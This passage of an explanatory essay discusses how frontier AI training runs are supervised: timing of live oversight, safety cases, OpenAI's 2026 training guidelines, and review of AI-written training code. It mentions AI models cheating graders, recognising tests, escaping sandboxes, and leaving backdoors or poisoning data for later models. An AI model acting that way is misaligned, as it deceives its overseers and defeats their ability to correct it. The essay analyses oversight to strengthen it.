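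The usual reply is to make everyone follow the same rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asks Congress for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do. Lehane is OpenAI's head of global affairs, and a company that has already paid for its monitoring would gain if its rivals had to pay too. That is a reason for someone other than OpenAI to set the threshold, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong. OpenAI's later proposal for shared checks between laboratories leaves the exact threshold open.

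Weak supervision can also cause a developer to lose its lead. OpenAI paused all training of its most capable models after the run in September that took two and a half hours to stop.

### How long can a problem run?

Live supervision is worth requiring if waiting for the next scheduled review would be too late and watching live would be soon enough. This depends on three lengths of time:

- H, the time from the start of a problem until it does serious harm that nobody can undo
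- R, the longest the problem could last before a scheduled review found it and someone stopped it
- L, the longest it could last under live supervision

If H is longer than R, scheduled reviews are enough. If H is between L and R, people need to watch live. If H is shorter than L, even live supervision is too slow, and the developer has to prevent the harm in some other way, for example by isolating the system, stopping it automatically or not starting it. This rule is an inference from the incidents and experiments described so far, and no law or company policy contains it. Nobody can measure H exactly, but five questions help to estimate it:

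1. How severe is the worst plausible harm?
2. Can people undo it?
3. Do updates arrive faster than people can detect a bad one?
4. Does the system influence its own training data or reward?
5. Can it act outside its training environment?

The effect of update speed is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a run updates its weights every five minutes. The 152 minutes between the alert and the stop in OpenAI's September incident would allow about 30 more updates. OpenAI's two 30-minute limits would allow 12, based on an inferred total of 60 minutes, since OpenAI states the limits separately. Composer updates no more than once every five hours, so a 152-minute delay would allow at most one more update. OPEN-1B updated every 30 seconds, so the same delay would allow about 300.

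Extra updates do the most damage when each makes the next one worse. If a model has learned to cheat its grader in 1% of episodes, and each update makes the cheating 10% more common, it would cheat in 3.1% of episodes after 12 updates and 17.4% after 30. This growth is likely only if the system influences its own data or reward, and a fault that earns no reward might not spread at all.

The developer could undo all 30 updates by restoring a checkpoint, but that would not undo the theft of a password from an outside computer. If the model can reach such a computer, H may be a few seconds, no matter how slowly the weights change.

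### A spam filter, a hospital and a frontier laboratory

The table applies the five questions to three systems. The last row is an inference from the answers above it.

| | Spam filter, retrained nightly | Hospital risk model, recalibrated monthly | Frontier reinforcement learning run with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible harm | Someone misses an important message | A patient dies for lack of closer monitoring | The model attacks outside computers |
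| Can people undo it? | Usually, if the filter keeps what it blocks | No | They can restore the weights, but often can't reverse outside actions |
| Updates and detection | One update a night, with complaints within hours | One update a month, with outcomes known after 30 days | An update every few minutes, with detection taking minutes to hours |
| Influence on its own data or reward | Yes, because users rarely correct messages they never see | Yes, through the care that patients receive | Yes, by design |
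| Action outside training | No, apart from sorting mail | Only through doctors | Yes, if the sandbox fails |
| Suitable supervision | Automatic tests and rollback, with periodic reviews | Approval of each version, with doctors judging each case | Approval before the run, isolation, live supervision and automatic stops |

Suppose the spam filter handles a million legitimate messages a day, and a bad update raises the share it blocks from 0.1% to 0.3%. It would block 2,000 extra messages before the next night's retraining. If the provider keeps blocked messages for 30 days, recipients can recover nearly all of them, so an engineer watching through the night would prevent very little harm. A program could test each new version on a fixed set of messages and restore the old version if the new one failed. Staff could also label a random sample of blocked messages every week to find mistakes that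 users never see. A filter that deleted messages, or screened a hospital's address for urgent referrals, would need closer supervision.

The hospital model from the earlier example estimates the risk of death within 30 days, and recalibration adjusts its estimates to match how often patients actually die. The calculation takes minutes, and an engineer who watched it would learn almost nothing. The outcomes needed to check the new estimates arrive much later. The hospital doesn't know what happened to the last patients scored in May until the end of June, when it is about to replace the June version too.

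Even then, one month may not provide enough cases. With 200 patients and a true average risk of 10%, the hospital should expect 20 deaths, but the number would vary by chance between 12 and 28 in about 95% of months. A version that put the average risk at 7.5%, a quarter too low, would predict 15 deaths, and a single month's results could easily fail to reveal the error.

The model also affects the data used to recalibrate it. Doctors monitor the patients it rates as high-risk more closely, some survive because of it, and the next recalibration lowers the estimated risk for similar patients. A pre-approved change plan could limit the size of each adjustment, but it would not make the outcomes arrive sooner. It would probably be better to recalibrate every three or six months and have the clinical committee approve each version. Doctors should still judge every recommendation for themselves,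 since an error could harm a patient on the first day. This live supervision of the model's use matters much more here than live supervision of its training.

The frontier run needs people on duty throughout, but an hour's delay is too long if the model gets out of its sandbox, which is why isolation matters so much. OpenAI says it has designed its network controls so that one compromised job or service does not by itself open a path to the internet. Since November, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), training has taken place offline, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. An automatic stop helps when H is shorter than the time people need to decide.

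Reinforcement learning does not always require this much supervision. The small driving program described earlier also learned from rewards, but it ran in a simulator and had no tools, so nobody needed to monitor it overnight.

### Safety cases for training

Before people can supervise a frontier run, someone has to decide whether it should start. A safety case is meant to support that decision. It has four parts, as Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, explain:

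- objectives, which define what counts as safe enough
- arguments that the system meets the objectives
- evidence for the arguments
- scope, meaning the conditions in which the case holds

The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe unless the case shows otherwise. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case whose objective is to keep the chance that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million per year. They also allow for a year of expected improvements in how people prompt the model and connect it to other software, and for a certain amount of extra training. Once the developer uses up these allowances, it has to write a new case.

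The scope of a safety case is especially hard to define for a training run, because training keeps changing the system that the case describes. A case written for the model at step 1,000 may be wrong about the model at step 10,000. It therefore seems that a safety case for training should expire at a set point, such as after a number of steps or a rise in a test score, and that the run should then pause until someone has reviewed the case.

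Buhl and colleagues mainly discuss release, though they note that a safety case could also inform a decision to begin training. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that most proposals for frontier AI depend too much on tests of the finished model. They point out that aerospace engineers consider a system safe because of the decisions they made throughout its design, and that tests without a crash are only part of the argument. They want developers to start the safety case when development begins and keep it up to date until they retire the system.

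### OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026

OpenAI's guidelines cover part of this earlier period. The safety documentation they ask for before a run starts or continues covers three areas, according to a detailed Chinese summary by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*:

- Alignment training. The developer reviews datasets automatically and by hand, adjusts its graders, and uses AI agents to find and repair tasks that a model could cheat on. It also tracks whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour in response.
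- Containment. The developer secures both the sandboxes and the research computers that run them, and keeps testing them for weaknesses. It stores records of everything agents do in reinforcement learning, evaluations and internal use in a form that nobody can alter.
- Monitoring. The system should catch nearly all known types of misbehaviour. Urgent alerts have a deadline, and the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges one in time.

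Another staff member then writes a dissent report, pointing out any flaws in the argument and giving an independent view of the risk. The training team has to answer it before the case goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run. This is stricter than the procedure in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in which an advisory group makes recommendations that the company's leadership can approve or reject.

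The leaders responsible for a run are also accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that this accountability should count in their performance reviews. Such reviews give leaders a good reason to prevent incidents, but also some reason not to classify a doubtful event as one.

Oversight bodies such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can read the case, and auditors should get enough access to check it. If someone discovers a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw, the company should have a plan ready to pause every affected run.

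The guidelines also say that, after a serious failure, researchers should look for the cause by removing parts of the training, or by generating new responses from a chosen point, and comparing the results. Staff can ask for the raw records and for samples from the misaligned model. The developer should be able to find every later use of that model, for example to generate data or grade other models, so that it can remove the effects if necessary. After an investigation, the company should publish its findings and the changes it has made.

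卜's summary gives no level of acceptable risk and no rule for what happens if the dissent report and the training team still disagree. All the vetoes it describes belong to OpenAI's own leaders, so an outside auditor who found the case unconvincing could report this but not stop the run. The automatic pause applies only when nobody responds to an alert, so it would not have stopped the September run, where a staff member acknowledged the alert promptly. OpenAI's August rule, under which work pauses by default, is better suited to that kind of failure.

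The guidelines are also voluntary, and OpenAI expects them to change as it learns more. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with American and European law, covers models the company has released, and internal models only in some cases.

### Rubber-stamping

A veto is of little use if nobody is willing to use it. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that merely confirms a decision already made. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics in other industries blame safety cases for creating false assurance. They also note that little empirical evidence exists on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. According to Feakins and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt thinks that arguing for a conclusion harms developers' reasoning, and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence.

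A dissent report answers part of this criticism because someone has the job of arguing the other side, but that person must be free to do it properly. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026, one of whom had helped lead its work on safety cases, made this point in a letter to the company's oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni warn in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI told reporters that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't easily settle that dispute, but employees' beliefs about it will affect how frank the next dissent report is.

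Developers could test the reviewers as well as the models. If senior leaders have approved all 50 safety cases they received, the cases may all have been good, or nobody may have read them closely. An independent team could occasionally submit a case with a serious planted flaw, such as a test result from the wrong checkpoint, and record whether anyone noticed. This extends the idea of planting faulty episodes among those that reviewers check. No laboratory appears to have announced such a test.

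### When AI writes the training code

The Beijing statement's rule is hard to apply when AI systems already take part in most of the work. Anthropic uses Claude Mythos Preview for coding, generating data and training models, sometimes without frequent human involvement, according to its April risk report. Anthropic considers the overall risk very low, but two of the dangers it examines are that a model could leave backdoors in code to help a later misaligned model, or poison the data that later models learn from. The model doesn't have permission to manage access controls, but the company says limits on what the model can reach are not enough to rule out any of the dangers.

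According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. In a laboratory that made 1,000 changes a day, about 120 would need no such help. The figure measures how many changes needed human contribution, not how many a human reviewed. An engineer might steer a change with one sentence and never read the code, or carefully read a change that an AI system wrote alone.

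Ordinary records don't always separate these cases. Git, the most widely used software for tracking changes to code, stores an author's name with each change. It copies this name from its settings, so changes an agent makes on an engineer's computer will often carry the engineer's name. Some coding agents add a line listing the model as a co-author, but anyone can delete it. Review tools record who clicked "approve", but not whether that person understood the change.

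For changes to training, a better record would show the exact request and who made it, which model version wrote the change, who or what reviewed it, and which person approved it for which run. It should also include the experiments behind the change. Suppose an AI system tries 200 changes that make no real difference, using a test with a 5% false alarm rate. About ten will look like improvements by chance, and a person who sees only the best one could confidently approve it. If the system has to log each experiment before running it, the reviewer will at least know about the other 199.

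People can't closely review every change. At 20 minutes each, reviewing 1,000 changes a day would take about 333 hours, or the work of 42 people on eight-hour days. If only 30 of those changes affect rewards, graders, training data, monitoring or the means of stopping a run, reviewing those 30 would take ten hours. It seems reasonable to require human approval for them and allow automated review for the rest.

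It isn't always obvious which changes belong in the group. Composer learned to make broken tool calls because of a rule for discarding invalid examples, and that rule probably looked like routine cleaning. A program could help by running the old and new code on the same few thousand saved episodes. If any reward changed, or if the new code kept a different set of episodes for training, a person would have to approve the new code. This test would not catch a change designed to take effect only later, so random human reviews of supposedly routine code would still be useful. Like the division into two groups, this test is an inference from the earlier cases and not an established practice.

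Some developers would control the timing of self-improvement instead of approving each change. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes a pledge by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei presents this as a way to prevent the fastest version of the self-improvement loop, in which a new model immediately starts work on the next, and to give researchers time to study the new model. He acknowledges that 14 days is much shorter than the 60 days or more discussed elsewhere in the same post. The rule is easy to check if the logs show which model did which work. But it doesn't specify how much freedom the model should have from day 15, so it can't replace the human approval that the Beijing statement calls for.

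Anthropic's safety roadmap, published in early 2026, also includes the goal of keeping comprehensive, central records of its critical AI development activities. AI systems would search these records for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or other AI systems. An investigator could use the records to find every grader that a particular model had edited, without asking each team. But if the system that searches the records is closely related to the model that wrote the code, it may miss the same problems, so people should also read a random sample of the entries it classifies as harmless.
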